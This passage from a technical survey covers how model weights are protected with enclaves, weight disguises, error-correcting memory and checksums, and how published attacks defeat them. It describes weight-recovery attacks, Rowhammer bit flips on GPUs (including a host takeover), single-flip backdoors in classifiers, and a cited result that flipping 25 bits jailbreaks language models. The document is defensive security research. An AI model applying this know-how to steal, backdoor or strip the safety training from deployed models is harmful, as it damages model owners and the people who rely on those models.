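Suppose the enclave takes the same *W*, now in ordinary arithmetic, multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The GPU receives the columns (8, 10) and (3, 6). For *x* = (2, 3) it returns (46, 24). The enclave swaps the entries back to (24, 46), divides them by 3 and 2, respectively, and gets (8, 23) again.

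ShadowNet scales and shuffles the filters of image models in this way and also masks their inputs. Soter multiplies each exposed layer by a single secret number and keeps a random selection of layers inside the enclave. TransLinkGuard, designed for transformers, shuffles the weights and relies on the enclave to shuffle the activations to match. At one point in each layer, the enclave takes an activation *a*, adds a mask *m*, applies a secret permutation ρ and sends the result to the GPU. The GPU holds ρ⁻¹*W*, so the permutations cancel:

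(*a* + *m*)ρ · ρ⁻¹*W* = *aW* + *mW*.

The enclave then subtracts *mW*. The mask stops an observer from working out ρ by comparing the activation before and after the shuffle.

### What the exposed weights give away

Zhang and colleagues tested five schemes against an attacker who uses public models. Developers often fine-tune a published model on private data, so most of the finished weights stay close to the published ones. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture, replaces its weights with any exposed on the GPU, and trains the result on the victim model's outputs for a small set of queries. In the tests, the number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the training set.

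They ran this attack on three image classifiers, with four datasets each. The table gives the stolen copy's average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box result, and its accuracy in one of the twelve cases, a ResNet18 that sorts images into 100 classes.

| Scheme | What the enclave protects | Average, relative to black-box | ResNet18, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.28 | 81.6% |
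| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 70.1% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 78.0% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 74.8% |
| Soter | Random 20% of layers; the others scaled | 3.76 | 79.3% |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear layers; the others scaled and shuffled | 4.28 | 78.5% |
| Whole model in enclave | Everything | 1.00 | 15.4% |

ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection, and the attackers recovered 95% of its disguised weights. The multiples are so large partly because the black-box attacker had very few queries. With more queries, an attacker would do better against a fully enclosed model and the multiples would shrink, but the exposed weights would still save the attacker most of the effort.

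The researchers also tried to work out whether particular images had been in the training data. Their average success rate ranged from 58% against Soter to about 70% against ShadowNet, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Putting more of the model in the enclave makes it harder to steal, but the four schemes with an adjustable split needed, on average, 82–95% of the arithmetic inside the enclave to bring theft down to the black-box level. The amount also varied unpredictably. When the enclave protected the last layers of one classifier, 39% was enough for two datasets, but the other two needed 100%. A developer would have to run the attacks on each new model to find a safe setting, and that setting might leave little work for the GPU.

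### Training the private part separately

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to developers choosing which weights to hide only after fine-tuning has spread private information through all of them. Their scheme, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged and attaches small private layers, called slices. Only the slices learn from the private data. The training program then removes the least important slices for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

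The enclave runs the slices and the nonlinear steps. The GPU runs only the public model's matrix multiplications, on activations masked as in Slalom, so it never holds any private weights.

Against TEESlice, the stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box ones, and the training-data attack did no better than guessing. The enclave did about 5% of the arithmetic. On the desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, on average 18 times as many as the enclave could alone, but it was still 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected GPU. The GPU's work took only 3% of the time, and the rest was spent on the enclave's work and on moving data in and out of the enclave.

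TEESlice needs a public model good enough to build on. A company that has trained a leading model from scratch has no such base, because all its weights are private. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approach would suit large language models fine-tuned by adding small matrices, but their only language test used BART, a much smaller model.

### Matching columns by direction

Other researchers kept the usual order, fine-tuning first, and looked for a better disguise. They had to address a weakness visible in the example above. Multiplying the column (1, 2) by 3 gives (3, 6), which is longer but points in the same direction, and shuffling the columns doesn't change their directions either.

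The ArrowMatch attack (2025) compares each disguised column with the columns of the public model that the developer started from. Fine-tuning usually changes a column's direction only slightly, so the best match reveals where the column belongs. The attacker then estimates the columns' lengths by training on some of the victim's answers. LoRO, published the same year, includes another attack based on closeness to a public model. This attack works against scaling, shuffling and masks that change only a few weights.

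Both projects also proposed defences. LoRO adds a low-rank matrix to the weights, meaning one built from a few columns and rows, so that the enclave can cheaply subtract its effect. ArrowCloak, from the team behind ArrowMatch, replaces each column *w*ᵢ with

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

and then shuffles. The numbers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret and differ between columns, but the secret vector *v* is the same for the whole matrix. This keeps the enclave's work small: it computes the product of *x* and *v* once, subtracts *q*ᵢ times that product from each output, and divides by *p*ᵢ.

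Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak by finding *v*. Every column of the disguised matrix contains some multiple of *v*, so the matrix varies most in that direction, and a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, can estimate it. In the three models where they checked, the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees off. The attacker removes that direction from both the disguised and the public weights, matches the columns by what remains, and then solves for *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ.

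The attack recovered 99.9–100% of the column positions in six models. The three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94–99.5% of test inputs. The attack needed no queries and took about 12 seconds for BERT-base, a small language model.

The ArrowCloak paper argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues found that the argument rewrites ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors, but doesn't show what a proof of hardness would need to show, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

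The obvious fix is to use several secret vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, using a task with two possible answers.

| Secret vectors | Column positions recovered | Agreement with victim | Enclave's correction, relative to running the matrices inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
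| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the stolen model is no better than guessing, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would if it ran all the protected multiplications itself. The last column gives operation counts, not measured time.

The attack depends on the public starting model. When Liu and colleagues used an independently trained GPT-2 instead, they recovered only 0.09% of the positions, and the rebuilt model performed close to chance. A developer who never published the base model would be safe from this attack.

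### Masks from a small fixed set

Saini and colleagues found a flaw that doesn't depend on a public model. It concerns the cost of *rW*, or *mW* in TransLinkGuard's notation. To avoid computing that product for every token, an enclave can prepare a few base masks *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ at startup, together with the products *n*₁*W*, …, *n*ₖ*W*. For each token it picks new random numbers α₁, …, αₖ and uses

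*m* = α₁*n*₁ + … + αₖ*n*ₖ.

The product *mW* is then the same combination of the stored products, which is quick to compute.

With ten base masks, every mask lies in the same 10-dimensional subspace of a space that has 14,336 dimensions in Llama-3 8B, so the masks are not random even though they look it. An attacker who learns the subspace can remove the mask from anything the enclave sends.

The simplest case has three dimensions and one base mask, *n* = (1, 2, 3). Suppose the secret permutation moves the first entry to third place, the second to first and the third to second. It turns *n* into (2, 3, 1).

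1. The attacker gives the enclave a vector of zeros. The enclave happens to pick α = 4 and sends out (8, 12, 4). The attacker now knows that every shuffled mask is a multiple of (2, 3, 1).
2. The attacker gives it (1, 0, 0). The enclave picks α = 5 and sends out (10, 15, 6).
3. This equals (10, 15, 5), a multiple of (2, 3, 1), plus (0, 0, 1). No other position for the 1 would fit, so the permutation moves the first entry to third place.

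In a real model, the attacker needs slightly more vectors of zeros than there are base masks, then one query for each dimension. For Llama-3 8B with ten base masks, Saini and colleagues needed 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes to recover this permutation for one layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours, plus the time for a smaller permutation between layers. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took 101 minutes. The attack program used a single thread, so an attacker could speed it up by using more.

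The result is an exact copy of the model. It scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

Using more base masks lengthens the attack only in proportion to their number, and a 128 MB enclave can hold at most about 56 of them for this model. Using a random subset each time doesn't help, because the resulting masks stay in the same subspace.

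Using fresh masks would stop the attack, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. For a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first token of the answer rose from 3.6 to 187 seconds. The enclave program used only one thread, so a parallel version would probably be faster, perhaps much faster on a server with many cores.

Saini and colleagues ran the attack on a simulation of TransLinkGuard with precomputed masks, which they argue any fast version needs. The attack also requires an active attacker who feeds false activations to the enclave. The enclave could reject these if it reliably checked the GPU's results, but the tests that some of these systems use to do this have the same flaw.

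### Soter's hidden tests

Soter tries to detect false results from the GPU by hiding test inputs among the real ones. At startup, the enclave stores ten random inputs to a layer and the correct output for each. During use, it takes a random linear combination of the ten inputs, shuffles it in with the real activations and sends the batch to the GPU. Because the layer is linear, the correct output is the same combination of the ten stored outputs. If the GPU's output differs, the enclave stops. TSQP, a scheme for models with low-precision weights, uses the same method.

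The test inputs all lie in one 10-dimensional subspace, which an attacker can find by recording two sets of batches from unrelated requests. The genuine activations in the two sets have nothing systematic in common, so the sets share only the directions of the tests. The attacker can then recognise each test and answer it correctly while altering everything else.

This worked every time once Saini and colleagues had enough batches to find the subspace, but the test was a simulation with artificial activations. Soter could have used fresh test inputs instead, but the enclave would then have had to compute each correct output itself.

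### Changing the key makes it easier

Zhou, Li and colleagues (September 2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined the disguises together. They showed that the weight transformations in seven published schemes, including Soter, TransLinkGuard, LoRO and ArrowCloak, are all special cases of one formula:

*W*′ = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.

Here *S* is a sparse mask (it changes only a few weights), *L* is a low-rank mask, and *D* and Π scale and shuffle the columns as before. If an attack works against the full formula, combining the same operations in a new way won't stop it.

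Their attack, Collapse, exploits the common precaution of regularly changing the secret keys so that an attacker can't build up knowledge about any one of them. The true weights stay the same under every key, so an attacker who compares four versions of the same matrix can line up the columns and separate out the low-rank mask. The attacker then matches the columns to a public model and finishes by training on at most 1% of the usual data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make these schemes weaker.

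They tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, copies stolen from models protected by five existing schemes and by the full formula were 90.0–90.6% accurate, compared with 91.1% for an unprotected model and 62.5% for a black-box attack. LoRO's low-rank mask, which its designers had introduced after breaking earlier schemes, offered no more protection than the others.

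Zhou and colleagues then proposed a disguise that combines two of the original columns in each exposed column and mixes the rows as well. This reduced the copies' accuracy to 62.2% on average, about the same as the black-box attack. However, for one small Qwen model, the copy was 67% accurate on a two-answer task, against 51% for the black-box attack.

The evidence for this defence is still thin, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested it only against the attack they built for the older schemes. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop. An attacker who knew about the mixing would look for a way to undo it.

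The new disguise takes about as long as ArrowCloak. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak, and the GPU's arithmetic took only about 5 of the 903. The model has 12 blocks, so a full pass would take around 11 seconds. The prototype ran Python inside the enclave and could surely be faster. The published comparison covers only other splitting schemes, so it is unclear how much time the split saves over running the block entirely in the enclave.

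### Disguising the whole model once

Most of the schemes above send data back to the slow enclave at every layer. In *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the enclave instead disguises the whole model once, before anyone uses it, and stores the result in ordinary memory. For each request, the enclave masks the input, the GPU runs the entire disguised model, and the enclave unmasks the output.

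Amulet disguises a matrix *X* as *PXQ*, where *P* and *Q* are random matrices. Multiplying on both sides mixes the rows and columns much more thoroughly than scaling and shuffling them. Nonlinear steps are harder because they act on each number separately, so undoing the mixing afterwards doesn't give the correct result. For these steps, Amulet packs the inputs into a larger matrix, disguises and processes that matrix, and then extracts the results.

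On models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the model unprotected. It was 8–9 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave and about 2.2 times faster than the best earlier disguising method. A chatbot would presumably need the enclave twice for every token, since each new token becomes part of the next input.

Mao and colleagues give a proof that the disguised model leaks nothing about the original weights. They assume a perfect enclave and allow the attacker unlimited queries, but they don't try to prevent copying through the model's answers or to hide the user's data from the device. If the proof is right, Amulet avoids the weaknesses of the other disguises. However, Saini, Zhou, Liu and their respective colleagues did not test their attacks on Amulet, and what happened to ArrowCloak's hardness argument is a reason to want an independent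 check.

### How much the enclave can do per token

Some of the failures were avoidable. DarkneTZ exposes fine-tuned layers, while TEESlice hides all private weights with only about 5% of the arithmetic in the enclave. Soter uses a single multiplier per layer, which hides almost nothing, although a separate multiplier for each column would require little extra computation. According to Zhou and colleagues, ShadowNet gives the GPU part of the information about its mask. The error in ArrowCloak's security argument was also avoidable, since slow hardware didn't cause it.

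Adding a completely random matrix *R* to the weights *W* would hide them well, but the enclave would then have to subtract *xR*, which takes as much work as computing *xW*. Designers therefore choose masks with some simple structure, such as low dimension, so that the enclave can remove them with little computation. Attackers have repeatedly used that structure to remove the masks too. Masks on activations and Soter's test inputs have the same problem, because the secure version of each requires the enclave to do a full matrix multiplication for each token or to have a large supply of results prepared in advance.

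This is a pattern in the schemes researchers have broken so far, but nobody has proved that every low-compute disguise must fail. The limit also applies to work done per token, not work done once per model, so Amulet's approach seems the most promising for phones and laptops. TEESlice is a reasonable alternative for a developer fine-tuning a public model.

The owner of an older server can switch to a newer GPU with a confidential mode, which is simpler than splitting the model. With well-configured software, this mode typically slows the GPU by a few percent. The TransLinkGuard-style system that Saini and colleagues measured was 13 times slower than an unprotected GPU and still failed to keep the model's weights secret.

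## Error-correcting memory and deliberate bit flips

An error-correcting code (ECC) uses a few extra check bits to protect a model's weights against changes in memory, while the enclaves and disguises described so far keep other people from reading the weights. The SECDED code corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. It handles stray faults well, but Rowhammer attacks can now flip so many bits that some words receive two or three flips.

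### A small SECDED code

A toy version protects four data bits with four check bits. In a word with bits numbered 1 to 8, the data bits are in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The memory controller sets bits 1, 2 and 4 so that the bitwise XOR (⊕) of the position numbers of all the ones in positions 1 to 7 is zero. Bit 8 is a parity bit that makes the total number of ones even.

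Suppose the data are 1011, which puts ones in positions 3, 6 and 7. Since 3 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 7 = 2, the controller sets bit 2 to one and leaves bits 1 and 4 at zero. The word now has four ones, an even number, so bit 8 is zero and the stored word is 01100110.

When the controller reads the word, it combines the position numbers again. The result, called the syndrome, is zero if nothing has changed.

| Bits that flipped | Word read | Syndrome | Number of ones | What the controller does |
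|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | 0 | Even | Returns 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 6 | Odd | Flips bit 6 back and returns 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 5 | Even | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 11001110 | 7 | Odd | Flips bit 7 and returns 0110 |

An odd number of ones means that an odd number of bits flipped. The controller treats this as a single flip, because one accidental flip is far more likely than three. If three bits flipped, the controller flips a fourth bit that was correct and records a successful repair. The new word is valid, so the controller detects no error on later reads.

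The number of check bits limits how much data such a code can cover. With *r* check bits, one serves as the parity bit and the other *r* − 1 can produce 2^(*r* − 1) − 1 different nonzero syndromes. Every position except the parity bit needs its own syndrome, including the *r* − 1 check bits. That leaves room for at most

2^(*r* − 1) − *r*

data bits, which is 4 for the toy code and 120 for a code with eight check bits.

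### What a few flips do to a model

*Terminal Brain Damage* mostly simulated the damage from flipping a weight's top exponent bit. In 2025, *GPUHammer* caused the same damage with real flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, with ECC turned off. The researchers found eight flips across four banks, which are separate blocks of a memory chip, and tried four of them on image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two hit the top exponent bit and reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. The other two hit fraction bits and reduced it by at most 0.08 percentage points.

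The attack took about half an hour per model. The researchers moved the model in memory up to 50 times so that the flip would hit a different weight each time, and on average eight tries were enough. The attack did little to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit in that format.

Random flips do much less harm to low-precision weights. A flip in an 8-bit integer weight can change it by at most 128 steps, for example from 5 to −123. But an attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs only a few more flips. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan ruined a ResNet-18 classifier with 13 flips among its 93 million bits, while 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by only 0.6%. They simulated the flips and chose the damaging ones with a search that needs full access to the weights, though not to the training data. Keeping the weights secret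 makes such a search harder but perhaps not impossible, since HyperTheft's substitute models revealed most of the victim model's critical weights.

| Source | Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18, 8-bit weights | 13 | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-20, 8-bit weights | 7–17 | 92.28% | Under 11% |
| *GPUHammer* | AlexNet | 1 | 56.66% | 0.10% |
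| *GPUHammer* | VGG16 | 1 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| *GPUHammer* | ResNet50 | 1 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| *GPUHammer* | DenseNet161 | 1 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| *GPUHammer* | InceptionV3 | 1 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

ResNet-20 sorts images into 10 classes and the other models into 1,000, so guessing would score 10% and 0.1%.

A backdoored model is harder for an operator to notice than one that has stopped working, because it behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might read every speed-limit sign as a stop sign when the trigger is present. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to insert a backdoor into a classifier with Rowhammer on real hardware.

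Earlier backdoors needed tens or even hundreds of bit flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to one for models with full-precision weights. On average across four image datasets, inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 99.6% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.06%. Testing on ordinary inputs would almost certainly miss a loss that small. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the idea to low-precision models.

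*ROBBIN* (2026) objects that these methods assume an attacker can flip any bit. It cites a figure of about 0.05% for the share of memory cells vulnerable to Rowhammer, and the vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip. This is a bigger obstacle for a backdoor than for an attack on accuracy. Changing any of many different weights can break a model, so the *GPUHammer* researchers could keep moving the weights in memory until a flip did damage. A backdoor needs a flip in one of a few particular places, so *ROBBIN* designs the backdoor around the flips that a given chip allows.

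All of these experiments used image classifiers. Lin and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak* (2025), which reports that flipping at most 25 chosen bits jailbroke language models, making them ignore their safety training.

### From CPU memory to GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh every row many times a second. Accessing one row rapidly makes the charge in nearby rows leak faster. If an attacker accesses the row enough times before the next refresh, a bit in a nearby row flips.

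Rowhammer has become easier as memory cells have shrunk. According to *GPUHammer*, the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in DDR4, and the A6000's GDDR6 memory needs about 12,300. Chip makers responded in DDR4 with a mechanism that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers found ways around it, and one attack on CPUs, Blacksmith, reached 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte.

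SECDED didn't stop deliberate bit-flip attacks on CPUs. Researchers defeated it in DDR3 memory in 2019 and in DDR4 servers in 2025. DDR5 memory has another error-correcting code inside each chip, but researchers have caused bit flips there too.

GPUs looked much safer at first. *GPUHammer* found about 16 flips per gigabyte, and the highest count among the next three attacks was 758. With so few flips, almost every affected word had only one flipped bit, which ECC could repair. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published GPUThor, which produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with ECC off.

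### Why more flips defeat the code

If *n* flips fall at random among *W* protected words, the expected number of words with two flips is roughly

*n*² / 2*W*.

Ten times as many flips therefore produce about a hundred times as many double flips. At *GPUHammer*'s rate, a whole 48 GB card would have about 770 flips among 3.2 billion 16-byte words. The formula gives 0.0001 double flips, so ECC's success against that attack is unsurprising.

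The next table applies the formula to the four memory banks that Lin and colleagues tested on each GPU. They counted bit flips in 16-byte words, their best guess at the unit of data that NVIDIA's error-correcting code protects.

| GPU | Flips per GB | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
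| A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

The researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips in total, only slightly more double flips than chance would produce. The attack causes so many flips that some words get two, and the attacker then looks for those words. It therefore doesn't need a special way to put two flips in one word.

### With error correction on

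Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three GPUs from a cloud provider that had ECC switched off and did not let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack took over all four GPUs with ECC on, which goes beyond what the researchers tested.

Hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour for each bank under attack, and one silent corruption. Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, so an attacker could use these errors to keep the GPU out of service. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, the GPU would be down 22.7% of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than a day, the GPU also reported that it was faulty enough to qualify for replacement.

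The silent corruption came from a triple flip. The GPU logged it as a corrected error and flipped a fourth bit, just as the toy code does. Lin and colleagues used it to alter the GPU's page table and then take full control of the host. This attack worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was on. They could also use 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors, because programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one, but they demonstrated that attack only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and using them took less than two minutes.

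They did not try to corrupt weights while ECC was on. An uncorrectable error would crash the model, which the operator would notice. A silent error would leave the model running with four wrong bits in one word. If those four bits were spread at random over eight 16-bit weights, at least one would flip a weight's top exponent bit about 23% of the time.

The takeover endangers the weights more than any single flip does. An attacker who can write to all of the GPU's memory can replace weights directly, without causing more flips. ECC wouldn't detect the change, because the memory controller computes new check bits for every ordinary write, whoever makes it.

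### What code does NVIDIA use?

NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues had to infer it. They conclude that the GPU divides each 32 bytes of data into two halves and protects each half with a separate SECDED code, with eight check bits for 128 data bits. Their main evidence is that the GPU sometimes corrected two bit flips in the same 32 bytes, as it would if the flips fell in different halves.

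This can't be quite right, because a SECDED code with eight check bits covers at most 120 data bits. A code that covered 128 could still correct every single flip, but it would miscorrect some double flips as if they were single ones. A well-designed code of this size can limit these miscorrections to about one in six double flips. If the A6000 used such a code, it should have silently miscorrected about 19 double flips in addition to the 94 it detected. Lin and colleagues report no miscorrected double flips, and the one silent corruption they found came from three flips.

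The uncorrectable errors are also odd. In each case, Rowhammer had flipped two bits, but the GPU returned data with 2 to 13 wrong bits, about five on average. An ordinary SECDED decoder changes at most one bit in each word, and it changes none when it detects a double flip.

A single code that uses all 16 check bits to protect the full 32 bytes would avoid the size problem, because SECDED needs only 10 check bits for that much data. It could use the spare bits to correct some double flips, which would explain the pairs that the GPU repaired. The error counts weakly support this explanation. With ECC off, the A6000 had 53 double flips when the researchers counted by 16-byte words and 102 when they counted by 32-byte words. The 94 errors with ECC on are closer to the second figure, but the two rounds of hammering may have differed in length or in the data used.

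None of this changes the main result, because the researchers observed the crashes and the silent corruption directly. It does make it harder to predict how often a different attack or GPU would produce silent errors.

### GPUs that showed no flips

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on 1 GB of memory in several other rented GPUs. They found no flips in the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory, the A30, which uses HBM2, or newer GDDR6 models such as the L4 and L40. They also found none in the A10 or a laptop version of the RTX 3080, which have the same type of memory as the four vulnerable GPUs and belong to the same generation. Memory type alone therefore doesn't show whether a GPU is vulnerable.

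Large models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM. *GPUHammer* found no flips on one of these, the A100, but neither study tested an H100 or a B200. The memory in those GPUs has an additional error-correcting code inside the chip, which repairs single flips before they can be seen from outside. If a test finds no flips, there may have been none, or the code may have repaired them. *GPUHammer* warns that this code can also miscorrect a word with more than two flips.

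Confidential mode assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, so no other customer has data in the same memory bank. This stops other customers from flipping bits in the weights, but it does not stop an untrusted program that the model's owner runs in the same virtual machine.

### NVIDIA's advice

In July 2025, NVIDIA responded to *GPUHammer* by telling customers to turn on system-level ECC. Its notice cited the researchers' finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Customers don't need to turn on the error-correcting code inside newer memory chips, because Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that have it enable it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

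Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates computing shared by research institutions, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as sufficient. It also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU, watch the error counters, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG adds that a driver update can't fully fix the problem because the flaw is in the hardware.

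The advice is sensible, but the IOMMU protects the host's memory, not the weights on the GPU, and it didn't stop the takeover that used a silent corruption. For a model owner, the advice against sharing GPUs is probably the most useful. A company that serves a large model usually fills whole GPUs anyway, so it loses little by not sharing them. Owners of smaller models, who may rent a slice of a GPU's time, are more exposed.

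### Is ECC worth its cost?

GDDR-based GPUs keep the check bits in ordinary memory, which uses space and bandwidth. SECDED takes 6.25% as much memory as the data it protects, or about 3 GB on a 48 GB card. *GPUHammer* measured a 3–10% slowdown on machine learning workloads with ECC on.

ECC seems worth the overhead for anyone serving a model. A single flip in unprotected memory can reduce a classifier to guessing without warning. ECC forces an attacker to find several flips in one word, and in the A6000 test, 94 of the 95 multi-bit errors caused a crash instead of a silent change. ECC also repairs accidental flips, which affect every operator, attacked or not.

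### Stronger codes and better memory

A stronger code could correct two flips in 128 data bits and detect three. A standard design for this needs 17 check bits, which would take about 13% as much memory as the data. If flips occurred at random across a whole 24 GB A5000 at GPUThor's rate, about 48 words would have three flips, which SECDED can miss, but the expected number with four would be only 0.07. The stronger code would therefore make silent errors very unlikely at today's rates.

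However, a higher flip rate could quickly eliminate that margin, because the number of words with four flips grows with the fourth power of the rate. A tenfold increase would produce more than 600 such words, and GPUThor raised the highest known rate on GPUs about 500-fold. Lin and colleagues also suggest Chipkill, a stronger code developed for server memory, but note that stronger codes may use more storage and bandwidth on GPUs.

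It would be better to prevent the flips. Per-row activation counting records how often the system has accessed each row, and the memory refreshes the neighbouring rows before the count gets high enough to risk flips. Unlike the older mechanism in DDR4, it doesn't rely on guessing which few rows to watch. A related feature, refresh management, gives the memory extra time for these refreshes. The DDR5 standard includes both. Lin and colleagues think refresh management may be one reason some GDDR6X memory showed no flips.

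Both methods require new memory chips or controllers, so they can't protect GPUs already in use. Nobody has measured the overhead of most such hardware defences on a GPU. Counting accesses stops only Rowhammer, so operators would still need ECC for accidental faults. Another option is a keyed tag on the data, which detects any number of flips but can't repair them.

### Watching the error counters

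Operators of existing GPUs can check the GPU's error records for signs of an attack. The GPU counts the errors it corrects and tracks the memory rows it has retired after uncorrectable errors. A sudden rise in either could mean that someone is hammering the memory, although a failing chip can cause a similar rise.

The flip counts suggest that monitoring corrected errors could work well while an attacker is still searching for a usable double flip. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found about 57,000 flips in the four banks of the A6000, but only 53 double flips. An attacker would therefore normally cause many corrected errors before finding a usable pair. They also have to search on the same GPU they plan to attack, because each chip has its own vulnerable cells.

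However, the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising, so an operator who checks it once a day could miss most of an attack. The GPU retires a row only after an uncorrectable error, so silent corruption doesn't trigger retirement. An attacker might also rent the GPU alone, find the weak cells, and return after another customer has loaded a model. The second visit could be short, since GPUThor needed less than two minutes once the search was done. To guard against this, the provider would have to keep error records from one customer to the next and take a suspicious GPU out of service before renting it again.

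## Checksums and authentication codes on stored weights

Error-correcting memory protects a few bytes at a time, whatever they contain. Because a model's weights don't change after loading, its owner can also protect them as a whole. The owner computes a short value, such as a checksum or authentication code, from the correct weights, keeps it somewhere safe and later compares it with a value recomputed from the stored weights. How well this works depends on how often the owner compares the values and on whether an attacker can alter the weights without changing the result.

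### Checking the file when it loads

In the simplest version, the developer runs each of the model's files through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, lists the results and signs the list with a private key. Before loading the model, the server hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and verifies the signature with the developer's public key. An intruder who alters a file also changes its hash, and can't sign a new list without the private key. If the files are encrypted with an authenticated cipher such as AES-GCM, the enclave performs a similar check when it decrypts them.

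A signed hash can't detect a bit that flips after loading. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who waits until the victim's model is loaded and ready to run. On real DDR4 memory, they needed an average of 1.4 flips in the model's program code to reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing. The file on disk stays intact, so hashing it again would find nothing wrong. A server may use the same copy of the weights for weeks, so its owner needs to keep checking the copy in memory.

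### Checksums and chosen changes

A good *b*-bit check misses a random change with a probability of about 2^−*b*, which is 1 in 256 for 8 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

Changes chosen by an attacker can escape a checksum much more often than random errors do. Suppose the check is a plain sum of 8-bit weights, and two of the weights are 5 and −3. Flipping the top bit of 5 gives −123, which lowers the sum by 128. Flipping the top bit of −3 gives 125, which raises the sum by 128. Both weights are now badly wrong, but the sum is unchanged.

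Cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), which are common in networks and storage, have the same weakness. In a *b*-bit CRC, each bit position has a fixed *b*-bit pattern, and flipping several bits changes the checksum by the XOR of their patterns. By linear algebra, any *b* + 1 positions include at least one combination whose patterns cancel out. An attacker who can flip any of 33 bits can therefore always find a change that a 32-bit CRC misses.

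An authentication code makes the effect of each change depend on a secret key. One common type divides the data into blocks, treats them as large numbers *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ and computes

*m*₁*k* + *m*₂*k*² + … + *m*ₙ*k*ⁿ

in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. Here *k* is the key, and a second secret value masks the result. To leave the code unchanged, an attacker's changes *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ must satisfy

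*d*₁*k* + *d*₂*k*² + … + *d*ₙ*k*ⁿ = 0,

which at most *n* values of *k* do. With 128-bit blocks, 140 GB of weights gives *n* ≈ 8.75 billion. An attacker who doesn't know *k* therefore succeeds with a probability of at most 8.75 × 10⁹ ÷ 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁹.

An unkeyed cryptographic hash is also safe as long as the attacker can't replace the reference value.

| Check | Random fault | Chosen change, reference value safe | Chosen change, attacker can also rewrite the reference value |
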